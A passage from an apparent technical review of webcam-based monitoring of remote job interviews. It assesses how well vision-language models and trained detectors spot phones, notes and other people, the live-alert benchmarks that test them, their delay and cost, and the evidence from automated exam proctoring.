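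Shi and colleagues tested 12 models on drawings, floor plans, photographs and synthetic images, and recommend an *S* of at least 1.5. The *S* at which a model found half of the objects ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28. Newer models need a lower *S*. On synthetic images, Gemini 3.8 needed 0.76 to reach 90% sensitivity and precision, and Gemini 4 needed 0.29. Synthetic shapes are probably easier to recognise than phones on a desk, because nothing covers them and the model gets a picture of the target to match. The drop in *S* from 1.8 to 0.6 doesn't apply to these Gemini models, because they spread about 1,090 tokens over every image, whatever its size. For them, the phone has an *S* of about 1 in both versions of the video, although the smaller version contains less detail.

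The newest models also did better on whole images. On unsplit architectural drawings, GPT-6.1 found 97% of the symbols, Gemini 4 found 85% and Claude Opus 5.5 found 83%. Splitting the drawings into overlapping views raised these figures to 100%, 98% and 92%. The overlap has to be at least as wide as the object being looked for, such as a phone, or the object could be split between two views.

Shi and colleagues also found that models miss objects when one request contains too much to search. Packing eight tiles into one request, with the symbols at the same size, cut GPT-5.6's detection rate from 77% to 47%. Combining eight webcam frames into one request to save money may reduce detection in the same way.

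Training can also help. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 15 models weak on small objects, then improved one of them by training it on 11,226 questions and answers about such objects. An employer with enough labelled frames could train a model in the same way to recognise phones and notes on desks.

### Confident misses and imaginary objects

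A model that can't make out a detail should say so, and Vohra and Xu let their models answer "not enough detail". They then looked at the questions that a model answered correctly from tiles but not from the whole picture, in which the detail had most likely been lost. On these questions, Claude and Gemini models chose "not enough detail" about half of the time. The Gemini models gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 70 or more out of 100 in 43% to 48% of cases, and the Claude models did so in 5% to 9%.

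An operator who uses Claude can therefore send a frame whole and resend it as tiles only if the reply is unsure. In the test, this policy scored within 1.4 points of tiling everything with Claude, but lost 2.7 to 3.7 points with Gemini. It may work less well for either model on a call, because a model that misses a phone can simply answer "no" to "is a phone visible?" without seeming unsure. When it can't find the car in a question such as "what colour is the car?", it's obvious that something is missing.

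The opposite error is object hallucination, in which a model reports something that isn't in the picture. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) lists possible causes, including noisy training data and strong language priors, which are expectations the model has learned from text. Phones and books often appear on desks in both pictures and text, so a model may report one when the frame shows only a dark rectangle beside a keyboard.

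An older model shows the effect of expectations. POPE, a standard test, asks whether a named object is in a photograph. *CAST* (2026) reports results on two versions of the test for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model from 2023. When the absent objects were chosen at random, the model wrongly answered yes to 197 of 1,500 questions about them, or 13%. When they were objects common in photographs generally, the errors rose to 274, or 18%.

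*CAST* also describes a correction that steers the model's attention. It reduced those 274 false yeses to 120, but increased the number of missed objects from 140 to 223 of the 1,500 present. The model made fewer errors in total, but its sensitivity fell from 91% to 85%, so it would be a worse monitor for an employer who cares most about catching phones.

Earlier researchers blamed models' tendency to answer yes on training sets in which the answer to most questions was yes. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* calls such explanations tentative. Whatever the cause, the operator can't predict from a model's name whether it will favour yes or no on a particular question, and has to test it on frames with and without violations.

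Newer models still make mistakes about whether an object is present. In the *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, GPT-5 answered 78.4% of such questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.4%. The questions spanned several images, which is harder than judging one frame, and both vendors have since released several generations of models. Current models are probably more accurate on a single webcam frame, but it is unclear from these scores by how much.

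The software can ask the model where the object is, then crop that region from the original frame, enlarge it and ask the model to check it again. This takes little extra computation and may remove some false alerts, although a dark rectangle that resembles a phone may still resemble one when enlarged.

### What trained detectors achieve on phones and notes

A detector that covers paper must be trained specifically to recognise it. In *AutoOEP*, Naveen, Singla and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on 21,200 images to find phones, scraps of paper, closed books, headphones, sheets of paper and watches. Their exam monitor uses a front camera to film the candidate and a side camera to film the desk. It classified activity as suspicious or normal with 90.7% accuracy, but its detector had a mean average precision of only 0.57.

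Mean average precision measures how well a detector finds objects and ranks its detections. A detection counts as correct if it has the right category and its box overlaps the true box enough. For the 0.57 figure, the area the two boxes share must be at least half of the area they cover together. The tester sorts the detections for one category from most to least confident and works down the list, calculating precision each time a detection matches another real object.

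Suppose the test images contain two phones and the detector makes three detections, of which only the first and third are right. Precision is 1/1 when it finds the first phone and 2/3 when it finds the second. The average precision is the mean of these, 0.83. An object the detector never finds counts as zero in this mean. The mean average precision is the mean of the average precisions for all the categories.

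At the threshold the team used, the detector found 54.0% of the items, which is a different measure from its score of 0.57, and 75.9% of its detections were correct. It found 84% of both the phones and the sheets of paper, but mistook 64% of the paper scraps for background. The study's figures for closed books contradict each other, because it reports a sensitivity of 49% but also says that the detector mistook 81% of the books for background.

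The 90.7% accuracy is for a different part of the system, which classifies short sequences of frames and doesn't need to find an object. It also uses head angle, eye direction and mouth movement. In the version that classified single frames, head angle was the most important input. An actor who turns towards hidden notes can set off this classifier even if the detector misses the notes. In a real interview, a candidate who is thinking might set it off too.

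The test behind the 90.7% accuracy was also small. The team recorded two staged videos of about ten minutes each and held back a fifth of the footage for testing, so the system had trained on other parts of the same recordings. It caught 63 of 64 cheating sequences and raised 9 false alerts. That accuracy implies about 44 clean sequences, so the system wrongly flagged about 20% of them.

Judging sequences instead of single frames raised the system's sensitivity from 80.5% to 98.4%, but it also seems to have made false alerts more common. The sequence version raised 9 false alerts on 44 clean sequences, a rate of about 20%. The single-frame version raised 58, a rate of 12%, in a much bigger test with 709 cheating cases and, by the same calculation, about 486 clean ones. Naveen and colleagues present the drop from 58 to 9 as a large improvement, but the counts aren't comparable because the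 tests differed so much in size. Even the comparison of rates is uncertain, since 44 clean sequences is a small sample.

There are hardly any separate figures for second screens. Özgen and colleagues grouped laptops with phones, and none of the six categories in *AutoOEP* is a screen.

*A Two-Stage, Object-Centric Deep Learning Framework for Robust Exam Cheating Detection* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reports better results on a much larger collection, which combines ten public sets of exam images and has 273,897 samples in all. The first stage of the system finds each person and crops the image to them, and the second labels the crop "cheating" or "not cheating". The system was 95.16% accurate. It caught 1,672 of 1,838 cheating cases (91%) and wrongly flagged 152 of 5,057 normal ones (3%).

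The team shuffled all the images before dividing them into training and test sets. If a source contained several frames of the same student, they probably ended up in both sets, and the system could score well by recognising the student or the room. The paper also gives two sizes for the test set, 27,391 images in the description of the data and 6,895 in the results, without explaining the difference. The team combined phones, papers and suspicious behaviour into one label, so the 91% can't be split into separate figures for phones and papers.

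Cropping the frame to the person raised accuracy from 78.52% to 95.16%, but Le and colleagues found that the system missed phones on laps and notes on desks outside the crop. It also flagged students who rested their chin on a hand or scratched their head. The employer's rules are mostly about what surrounds the candidate, so the monitor needs the whole frame rather than a crop.

Taj, Wazan and Bey (2026), in *The three-eyed invigilator*, report that the best combinations of models detected 90% of cheating across six scripted scenarios, using a device that can rotate. They may not do as well with interview candidates, who don't follow a script. Results from all these systems suggest that a trained detector can do well at spotting phones in plain view. There is less evidence for detecting paper, and it comes from a camera that overlooks the desk, which the employer's candidates don't have.

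### Blur, darkness, compression and virtual backgrounds

Blur removes the edges and fine texture that often distinguish a phone from a wallet. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that models that process an image at several scales may handle blur better than those that resize every image to a fixed size first. It also cites a benchmark in which accuracy on clean images was only weakly related to robustness, so the best model on clear frames may not be the best on blurred ones.

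*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) measured how much damaged images lowered scores on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam-style questions with pictures. At the highest severity, motion blur lowered InternVL3.5-4B's score by 5.9 percentage points, and reduced resolution lowered Gemma3-12B's by 5.9 and InternVL3.5-8B's by 6.5. Covering the centre of the picture lowered Gemma3-12B's score by 5.6 points. InternVL3.5-8B's largest loss was 12.3 points, from zoom blur, the streaking seen when a camera zooms during an exposure. These are fairly small open models, and a question about a chart may still be answerable after damage that would hide a phone.

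Darkness and compression seem to do less harm than blur on average. In *CLEAR* (2026), the model Bagel scored 56.4% under heavy motion blur, 57.6% in heavy darkness and 61.2% under heavy JPEG compression, averaged over six benchmarks. Extra training on damaged images raised these scores by 7.2, 6.3 and 4.9 points. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) reports that an unmodified model's accuracy on questions about photographs fell from 59.3% under the mildest blur to 55.3% under the strongest. Accuracy barely changed between the mildest and strongest underexposure (59.6% to 60.1%), or between the mildest and strongest JPEG compression.

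Averages like these can hide a severe loss on one kind of object. Most questions about a photograph concern something large, which remains recognisable in a dark picture, but a black phone on a dark desk may disappear. JPEG compression is also only a rough substitute for video compression. A weak connection often lowers a call's resolution as well, which may matter more than compression for small objects. The operator should therefore record the resolution of each incoming frame and treat those below a minimum as "unclear".

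These figures don't cover virtual backgrounds. The call software tries to separate the candidate from the room and replaces everything else with a picture, so it can erase a second screen or a helper before the monitor receives the frame. It can also cut off part of an object in the candidate's hand. Background blur leaves large shapes visible but may hide a sheet of notes. A better model can't recover what the software has removed, so the employer should ban both effects and have the monitor check for them at the start of the call and periodically after that.

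## Raising alerts on a live stream

A monitor on a live call has to time its alerts using only the frames it has received so far, whereas a frame test supplies a preselected image. Suppose a dark shape appears in the doorway behind the candidate. Software that analyses the recording afterwards can check whether the shape moves in the next ten seconds. A live monitor can alert immediately and risk reporting a coat, or wait and risk reporting a real helper late.

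The monitor also has to stay silent for most of the call. If a flatmate stands in the room for 40 seconds of a half-hour interview sampled at one frame per second, the correct answer is "no" for 1,760 of the 1,800 frames. If the candidate is honest, the correct answer is "no" for every frame.

Software can poll the model by asking it the same question at fixed intervals, with code that turns a "yes" into an alert. Alternatively, the model can get one instruction at the start, such as "tell me when anyone else comes into view", and then has to alert without being asked again. Models have done badly with both methods in tests on streaming video, although most of those tests were harder than spotting a second person on a webcam.

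### Warning of an accident before it happens

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *PaSBench-Video*, tested 13 models on 740 videos of driving, daily life, healthcare and industrial work. An accident happens in 481 of the videos, and nothing dangerous happens in the other 259. For each accident video, annotators marked the first frame in which the danger was visible and the first frame of the accident. In one video, an infant starts to climb the rail of a crib about 8 seconds before falling. In another, a car brakes 1.5 seconds before a cyclist is hit.

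The software queried the model after every 0.3 seconds of video. Each time, the model received the last three seconds of frames and its own notes on the scene so far. The prompt limited warnings to concrete, visible risks that someone could act on. The video paused until the model answered, so slow models were at no disadvantage.

Zhao and colleagues scored the warnings in four ways, each stricter than the one before:

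1. The model gives any warning at least one second before the accident, even if no danger is visible yet.
2. At least one warning comes after the danger becomes visible and at least one second before the accident.
3. The first warning falls within that period.
4. The first warning falls within that period and also names the right danger.

The table shows four of the models, with results combined across the four kinds of scene.

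| Model | 1. Any warning | 2. Any timely warning | 3. First warning timely | 4. Timely and right danger | Safe videos with a false warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 31% | 20% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 75% | 28% | 14% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 35% | 19% | 12% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 16% | 11% | 3% | 12% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the top score on the strictest measure, at 20.0%. It scored 94% on the loosest measure, but it also raised warnings in 83% of the safe videos, and a model that warns that often will usually have a warning in the right place by chance. Judging a live monitor by its first warning is fairer, because that warning interrupts the call or summons a reviewer.

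Even the 20.0% may overstate Gemini's performance. The team used Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Qwen model to screen the candidate videos, and kept only those in which both models judged the danger visible and avoidable. This screening probably removed videos that Gemini couldn't understand.

Across the 13 models, the strictest score correlated at 0.64 with the share of safe videos that drew a false warning, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how readily they warn and hardly at all in how well they recognise danger.

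That claim is somewhat stronger than the data support. A correlation of 0.64 leaves more than half of the variation in scores unexplained, and with only 13 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.88. Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.7 both scored 14% on the strictest measure, but Gemini gave false warnings in 27% of the safe videos, compared with 47% for Opus. An employer who compares several models may therefore find one that raises fewer false alerts and catches just as much.

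The kind of scene made a bigger difference than the model. In daily-life scenes, Opus 4.7 gave a correctly timed first warning in 56.2% of the accident videos and a false warning in 22.7% of the safe ones. In driving scenes, the figures were 6.2% and 81.9%. These figures cover only the video collections that also supplied safe footage. Across all the accident videos, the correctly timed shares were 41.3% for daily-life scenes and 12.4% for driving scenes. Opus gave an average of 38.9 false warnings per safe driving clip, or about one for every three times the software queried it. These clips lasted 36 seconds on average.

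Zhao and colleagues suggest that danger at home often looks unusual in itself, like open flames or a person who appears at 2:30 in the morning, while a car about to crash looks much like any other car in traffic. If they are right, the employer's "no other person" rule resembles the home scenes, because a second face is out of place whatever the person is doing. A rule based on gaze resembles the driving scenes, because a candidate reading hidden notes can look just like one who is thinking.

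The footage most like a webcam call is a set of 95 safe clips from home cameras, averaging about 27 seconds. Of the 11 models with separate results for these clips, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave false warnings in the fewest (11.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the most (61.1%). Even Haiku's rate would be far too high for a half-hour call. But the models had to detect any kind of danger, whereas the employer can name three forbidden things.

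The models also often misidentified the danger. On average, only 57% of a model's correctly timed first warnings named the right one. Among 504 that were wrong, 37% named the wrong object of the right kind, such as a bus in the next lane instead of the car pulling out, and 34% named the wrong kind of thing, such as a pedestrian instead of a vehicle. A call monitor could similarly report a phone when the candidate is holding notes. Its alert should include the frame so that the reviewer doesn't search for the wrong object.

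### Naming what to look for

In the surveillance study by Yao and colleagues, adding a list of anomalies to the prompt raised the sensitivity of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite several times over with one-second clips, and by more with three-second clips. With a medium-length prompt that described anomalies only in general terms, the model caught 4.5% of the anomalous clips, and all of its alerts were correct. With the list added to that prompt, it caught 53.3%, and 81.2% of its alerts were correct.

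Yao and colleagues summarise each result as an F1 score, which combines precision *P* and sensitivity *S* in one number:

*F*1 = 2 × *P* × *S* / (*P* + *S*)

F1 combines precision and recall, and is 1 for a monitor that catches everything without a false alert. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a monitor that misses nearly everything scores poorly even if its few alerts are all correct. The general prompt had perfect precision but an F1 of only 0.09. With the list, F1 was 0.64, the highest in the study.

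Monitors with similar F1 scores can also differ in ways that matter to an employer. The invented interview monitor, with a sensitivity of 80% and a precision of 50%, has an F1 of 0.62, almost the same as the best surveillance prompt. Yet it misses far fewer violations, and a much larger share of its alerts are false. F1 also doesn't count the times a monitor correctly raises no alert, so it doesn't show what share of honest candidates the monitor would flag.

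Suppose the model gives each clip a hidden score and answers "yes" above some threshold, which the wording of the prompt might shift. Three anomalous clips score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three normal ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. If a cautious prompt puts the threshold at 0.8, the model catches one of the three anomalies with no false alerts, for an F1 of 0.50. If another prompt lowers the threshold to 0.45, the model catches two anomalies and raises one false alert, for an F1 of 0.67. The scores haven't changed, so the model is no better at telling anomalous clips from normal ones.

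Listing anomalies in the prompt may improve the model's hidden scores as well as lower the threshold. Running, for example, is normal in a park but may be suspicious in a restricted area, and a model can't apply local rules that aren't in the prompt. The study can't separate the two effects because the model gave only yes-or-no answers.

Yao and colleagues tried 13 prompts with three clip lengths on two sets of footage. The list raised F1 in 77 of the 78 combinations, though the size of the gain varied. On the second set, which has sharper pictures, the best F1 was only 0.48. Longer clips helped on the first set but made little difference on the second. A call monitor may therefore gain much less from a list than the best case here suggests.

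### Letting the model decide when to speak

*TRACE* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight publicly available systems that have to respond without being prompted each time. Each received one frame per second and a single instruction at the start. The 407 monitoring tasks contained 1,270 periods in which a response was due. For an event, the period lasted for five seconds after it occurred or until the next event, whichever came first. For a state, such as "someone is standing", the period lasted as long as the state did.

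| System | False alarms (share of responses) | Missed periods (share of periods) | Average score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| JoyAI | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| LiveCC | 65% | 0.3% | 13% |
| MOSS-VL | 41% | 47% | 8% |
| ThinkStream | 74% | 68% | 0.5% |
| VideoLLM-Online | 82% | 60% | 0.2% |

These rows include the best and worst results of all eight systems. False alarms made up 41% to 82% of responses, and the systems missed 0.3% to 68% of the periods.

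The two percentages have different denominators. By TRACE's definitions, the monitor in the example of 100 interviews has a false-alarm rate of 50% (4 of its 8 alerts) and a miss rate of 20% (1 of 5 violations), although its false-positive rate is only 4%. TRACE can't provide a false-positive rate because every one of its monitoring tasks includes something worth reporting. It also leaves mistaken responses after the last period out of its false-alarm count.

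LiveCC missed only 4 of the 1,270 periods, but that doesn't make it a good monitor, because any response that begins during a period prevents a miss, even if the answer is wrong. A system that responds almost continuously would miss similarly few periods. LiveCC's answers scored only 13% on average.

TRACE also shows why the instruction should be precise about timing. "Alert me when someone starts opening the door" refers to one moment, while "Report while someone is standing" applies for as long as the person stands. If the employer asks for an alert when another person *enters*, the monitor has one brief chance to detect the entrance, and a helper who was in the room from the first frame never triggers the alert. If the employer asks for a report whenever another person is *visible*, the monitor can detect the helper in any frame that shows them.

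*OmniPro* (2026) tested three systems of this kind and counted an alert as correct if it had the right content and came within three seconds of the right time. The best system, MiniCPM-o 4.5, had an average F1 of 20.9% over nine tasks. It scored 44.2% at announcing events such as a doorbell or a whistle, but 14.9% with the sound removed. The task closest to the employer's is reporting a change of state, such as a person standing up, and the system scored 24.3% on it with sound and 23.3% without. In TRACE, which has no sound, the same system missed 65% of the periods, and 80% of its responses were false alarms.

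MiniCPM-o's average fell from 29.1% for events in the first minute of a video to 0.3% for events after the third minute. A monitor with that weakness would be useless for most of a half-hour interview. Polled models also did worse later in a video. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 38.5% to 17.9%, but each poll sent it every frame since the start, so its input kept growing. A monitor can avoid that growth by sending only the latest frame, which is enough to check who is in the picture now.

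A monitor that polls recent frames can still be unreliable. *StreamArena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) set 774 monitoring tasks in videos at least an hour long. People got 91.5% of them right. The best system, the team's own StreamMind, got 11.6%, although it checked the latest four frames every two seconds. It scored 16.6% when the event came within 30 seconds of the instruction and 7.5% when the event came more than four minutes after it. People scored 83.4% on those longer waits.

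StreamArena's scoring is much stricter than an employer needs. An alert must come between half a second before the event and two seconds after it, whereas an employer would accept an alert three seconds after a helper appears. Only the first alert counts, so one early false alarm fails the task, and a longer wait before the event leaves more time for a false alarm.

People may also be unable to label event times precisely enough for such tight limits. When Ma and colleagues rechecked the event times they had taken from two older test sets, they made 150 changes to the times for monitoring tasks. Half of the changes were larger than about two seconds, and a tenth were larger than 20 seconds. An employer testing a monitor against hand-labelled start times should allow several seconds either way.

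### Simpler rules and newer models

The employer's task is easier than most of these because the model only has to recognise a named thing already in view, rather than foresee a crash or follow the plot of a film. The VLM that monitored a home for falls went 76 hours without a false alarm, which suggests that such long stretches are possible when the question is narrow.

Most of the models in the streaming tests have successors. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on games and web tasks with time limits. The highest success rate was 44%. Time pressure explains much of the difficulty. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks when the game or website paused until the model responded, but 14% and 24%, respectively, when it kept running.

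More reasoning sometimes lowered the success rate in real time, as when GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 16% to 8% at a higher reasoning setting. A late answer does less harm to a call monitor than to a player, because the monitor doesn't have to steer anything. Still, an operator should try the lowest reasoning setting first and raise it only if accuracy on test calls improves enough to justify the wait.

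Newer models can also keep an earlier conclusion after the picture has changed. In one of the web tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had correctly closed the sale of a cancelled cruise. An update then reopened it, but the model waited ten seconds and moved on, even though it had received the new screen. A call monitor could make the same mistake if it has already classified the candidate as alone. Zhao and colleagues passed the model's notes on the scene from one check to the next but left out its earlier decisions on whether to warn. A call monitor should do the same if it keeps notes at all.

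### Delay and cost

Zhao and colleagues also measured how long the models took to answer, but didn't penalize delays. A model had to answer within 0.3 seconds to keep up with the video. The fastest, GPT-5.4 mini, took a median of 3.5 seconds, and the slowest 5% of a model's answers typically took two to five times its median or longer. Two small Qwen models that the team ran on its own hardware took more than 100 seconds.

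The systems in TRACE, which mostly process frames as they arrive, were much faster, with median delays of 0.2 to 2.1 seconds. But those medians cover only the responses for which the software recorded a start time, which were 34 of 503 for VideoLLM-Online.

A call monitor can tolerate more delay than a crash warning. Suppose it takes a frame every *D* seconds, gets each answer after *L* seconds and raises an alert after *k* positive frames in a row. If the model recognises a violation in every frame, the alert comes at most *kD* + *L* seconds after the violation starts. The delay is longest when the violation starts just after a frame is taken. With one frame per second, three positive frames and a 3.5-second answer, the maximum delay is 6.5 seconds. If the answer takes five times as long, it is 20.5 seconds.

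Either delay is acceptable if a reviewer looks at the alert after the call. If the software is meant to ask the candidate to show the desk, a 20-second delay gives the candidate enough time to hide the notes. The software should therefore save each frame when it sends it, so that the evidence is still available if the reply is slow.

A slow model can still check every second of a call if the software sends a frame each second without waiting for replies. With a 3.5-second delay, up to four requests will be waiting at once. This works only if each request is independent. In PaSBench-Video, each check needed the notes from the one before, so the checks couldn't overlap.

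Zhao and colleagues estimated the cost of monitoring one camera for a day at May 2026 prices. The open-weight models cost $49 to $109, the top proprietary models more than $2,000, and Claude Opus 4.7 up to $12,000. The estimates assume 28,800 checks a day, or one every three seconds. At the rate used in the test, one every 0.3 seconds, the costs would be ten times as high.

Checking a half-hour interview every three seconds takes 600 checks, which would cost between $1 and $2.30 with the open-weight models and as much as $250 with Opus 4.7. The employer's monitor should be much cheaper to run, because each of those checks covered up to 31 frames and asked for a written explanation. The monitor would need only a yes-or-no answer and one frame per second, or 1,800 frames for the whole interview instead of as many as 18,600.

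Running an object detector before the model would cut the bill further. If the detector forwarded 5% of the 600 checks, the model would process only 30, and the cost would fall from $250 to $12.50.

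## What automated exam proctoring has shown

Remote exams provide the longest field record of software that uses a webcam to check whether people follow rules. Researchers were already testing students' reactions to one such product in 2009. Most of the record concerns tools older than VLMs. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) lists face detection, gaze detection, keystroke analysis, locked browsers, and object recognition for banned items such as calculators. Even the 2026 exam monitor by Le and colleagues doesn't use a VLM. The record therefore can't establish how often a VLM would misjudge a frame, but it does show how candidates and reviewers behave when software monitors an exam.

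The evidence from automated proctoring also has a large gap, because exam providers can review their alerts and count the false ones but never learn about the cheating that nobody noticed. Measuring sensitivity requires knowing who is cheating.

### The Twente trial

*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial at the University of Twente in the Netherlands in which the researchers knew who was cheating. They paid 30 computer science students to take a mock exam under Proctorio, a widely used proctoring product. They told six of the students to cheat without getting caught. The other 24 worked honestly, but five of them were told to act nervous by moving, looking around or muttering more than usual.

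| | Cheaters caught | Honest students suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Proctorio | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| Human reviewers | 1 of 6 | 1 of 24 |

Proctorio combines video, audio and keyboard data into a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and by default counts 60 or more as high. Nobody scored above 51. A lower threshold would hardly have helped, because the six cheaters ranked 3rd, 10th, 13th, 24th, 26th and 28th by score. A reviewer would have had to open almost every recording to reach all of them.

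The team then used its knowledge of who had cheated to look for settings that would place each cheater in the most suspicious 20%, the share that another Dutch university recommends always reviewing by hand. No combination of settings worked for three of the six. This is stronger evidence against the software than the zero in the table, because the team could tune the settings for known cheaters and a customer couldn't.

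The human result is harder to interpret. The six reviewers were staff members who didn't know which students were cheating, but Proctorio's scores determined how closely they looked. They were supposed to watch a recording in full if it scored above 30, check only the marked moments if it scored between 21 and 30, and spot-check the rest. Three cheaters scored above 30, two scored 25 and one scored 13. The reviewers caught only one cheater, so they missed at least two of the three whose recordings they were supposed to watch in full. They reported that watching whole recordings was so boring that they all switched to clicking on the marked moments. They also couldn't see anything below the students' chests, and the room scans were often blurred or left out the desk.

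Because the trial had only six cheaters, the software's true sensitivity could be well above zero. The cheaters were also unusually capable. They studied computer science, could discuss their plans with each other, and had been asked to concentrate on technical methods. Much of their cheating took place on the computer, where a webcam is little help. None of them tried openly working with someone in the same room, so the trial provides almost no evidence about the employer's "no other person" rule.

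The study provides slightly more evidence about "no documents". Bergmans and colleagues asked for technical methods of cheating because an earlier, informal test had suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect traditional ones such as cheat sheets. They give no figures for that test.

Acting nervously didn't get any honest student flagged, but that is little comfort when the software flagged nobody at all.

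Proctorio's spokesperson, David Lux, responded to the Twente study by referring Motherboard, a news site, to three others that he described as multi-disciplinary and based on more robust samples. The Twente sample was indeed small and narrow, as Bergmans and colleagues acknowledge. But Motherboard found that none of the three other studies was a controlled experiment. They used surveys or statistical models to estimate cheating rates and student attitudes, so they couldn't show how many cheaters the software catches.

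### Alerts in a real exam

Proctoring software can also raise false alarms. *Remote versus on-site proctored exam* (Andreou, Peters and colleagues, 2021) reports on 472 candidates who took a Belgian admission exam for general practice training at home under purpose-built software. The software flagged 22 candidates, or about 5%, all for background noise, and reviewers found no fraud. Human proctors flagged two more for typing too much in a multiple-choice exam, but those candidates were only searching for words in the reading text.

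The precision was therefore zero. The sensitivity is unknown, because the candidates may all have been honest or the cheaters may all have gone unnoticed. The team had tried the software on volunteers beforehand and found it so sensitive to sound that they doubled the alert threshold, but each of the 472 candidates still set off at least one noise event.

These false alerts are a poor guide to the ones a VLM would raise, because the software flagged only sound, browser use and lost connections. The video was for the human proctors. But an employer who adds microphone or browser alerts to a visual monitor should count them separately. Otherwise, alerts caused by street noise could make the few that show a second person easy to miss.

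### Detection and deterrence

Software that catches nobody can still discourage cheating if candidates believe it works. Most of the Twente students thought proctoring would prevent cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compare it to a placebo. The researchers also think it rules out the most casual cheating, such as two students sitting side by side and sharing answers.

Researchers usually look for deterrence by comparing supervised and unsupervised exam scores, reasoning that if people do better when nobody is watching, some of them are probably cheating. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (Scherrer, Petry and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Steger and colleagues of 49 studies published between 2001 and 2017. Unsupervised scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the average unsupervised person did better than about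 58% of the supervised ones. The gap was larger on tasks that were easy to solve with an internet search. Of 14 more recent studies that compared scores, nine found lower scores under proctoring, two found no difference and three had mixed results.

Many of these studies involved a supervisor in the room, and the evidence for webcams is less consistent. Bergmans and colleagues summarise an experiment by Alessio and colleagues with 147 students of medical terminology, in which the students without online proctoring scored 14% higher and took twice as long. *Utilizing webcam-based proctoring to deter misconduct in online exams*, by Hylton and colleagues, compared two groups on the same course and found no statistically significant difference in scores, although the proctored group finished significantly faster. Hylton and colleagues suggest that anxiety may explain the proctored group's slightly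 lower scores.

Vazquez and colleagues studied 974 economics students, in work that Bergmans and colleagues also summarise. In the face-to-face course, students without a proctor scored 11% to 15% higher than those with one in the room. In the online course, the gap between unproctored and web-proctored students was 5% on the first exam and 0.8% on the second. Webcam proctoring may have deterred less cheating, or there may have been less cheating to deter online, since students taking an exam in the same room can also help each other.

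*Cheating in online courses* (Dendir and Maxwell, 2020) compared scores in two courses before and after they began recording exams by webcam. The content and assessments otherwise stayed the same. Scores fell in both courses, by 10% to 20% on average according to Bergmans and colleagues. Student characteristics also predicted scores better once recording began, as one would expect if cheating had previously made the scores of strong and weak students more alike.

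But before-and-after comparisons can mislead. *Changes in Academic Performance after Transitioning to Remote Proctoring* followed first- and second-year pharmacy students who moved from in-person to remote supervision. Scores fell significantly among the 190 first-year students and rose significantly among the 194 second-year students. Someone who studied only one group could have confidently concluded that remote proctoring lowers scores or that it raises them, depending on the group. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) makes the same objection to comparisons between cohorts, because cheating, stress from proctoring and other changes between terms can all contribute to the difference in scores.

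Researchers also disagree about what similar scores mean. In *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, Chan and Ahn (2023) found a correlation of 0.59 between students' scores on unsupervised online exams and supervised in-person exams, compared with 0.74 between the two halves of a semester with only in-person exams. They concluded that cheating was either uncommon or didn't help much. Newton objected that average scores were higher online. In *Reply to Newton*, Chan and Ahn answered that a teacher can correct for a general rise by making the exam harder or changing the grade boundaries, if the exam still ranks students in much the same way.

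That defence depends on how much change in test-takers' rank one will accept. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* cites a pooled correlation of 0.58 from earlier studies that tested the same people with and without proctoring. The researchers who calculated this almost identical number interpreted it as a sign of considerable changes in rank. For an employer choosing one candidate from a shortlist, a change in rank matters more than a change in the average.

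OISE, the education institute of the University of Toronto, describes four preregistered field experiments with more than 700 second-year students, who cheated less when they were unsupervised. Unlike the score comparisons, these experiments measured cheating directly. The researchers attribute the result to trust, which they contrast with traditional direct supervision. It is unclear whether the result would carry over to job interviews, where the candidate and the employer have usually never met.

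Monitoring can also change who takes part. In an experiment by Karim and colleagues with 295 participants, which Bergmans and colleagues summarise, 30% withdrew from the proctored test and 19% from the unproctored one. To account for this, Scherrer and colleagues randomly assigned people who accepted a webcam to be recorded (74) or not (75), and kept those who refused (77) as a third group. Proctoring had no significant overall effect on scores, but participants received a fixed payment and had little reason to cheat. The recorded group did better than those who refused on a test of creative thinking. Comparing people who accept monitoring with people who refuse it can therefore mix the effect of the webcam with differences between the groups.

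If announcing the monitor does deter candidates from breaking the rules, a smaller share of its alerts will be correct. In the example of 100 interviews with 5 rule-breakers, precision was 50%. If the announcement halved the number of rule-breakers and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, the monitor would catch 2 on average and still flag about 4 honest candidates. Precision would fall to 33%, although the employer would be better off.

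### Remote against in-person supervision

Studies that compare remote proctoring with a supervisor in the room usually find almost equal scores. The table shows three studies from medical education: one of the Belgian admission exam, one of an American exam for orthopaedic residents (*Effect of Remote Proctoring of the Orthopaedic In-training Examination on Scores*), and one of a Dutch test of medical knowledge (Ravesloot, Donkers and colleagues, 2026, *Computer Testing, Formative or Summative, and Proctoring*).

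| Exam | Size of the comparison | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian admission exam | 472 remote, 121 in person | Medians of 77.7% remote and 78.1% in person |
| Orthopaedic residents | 2,571 remote, 1,834 in person | Means of 162.2 remote and 163.0 in person, out of 267 |
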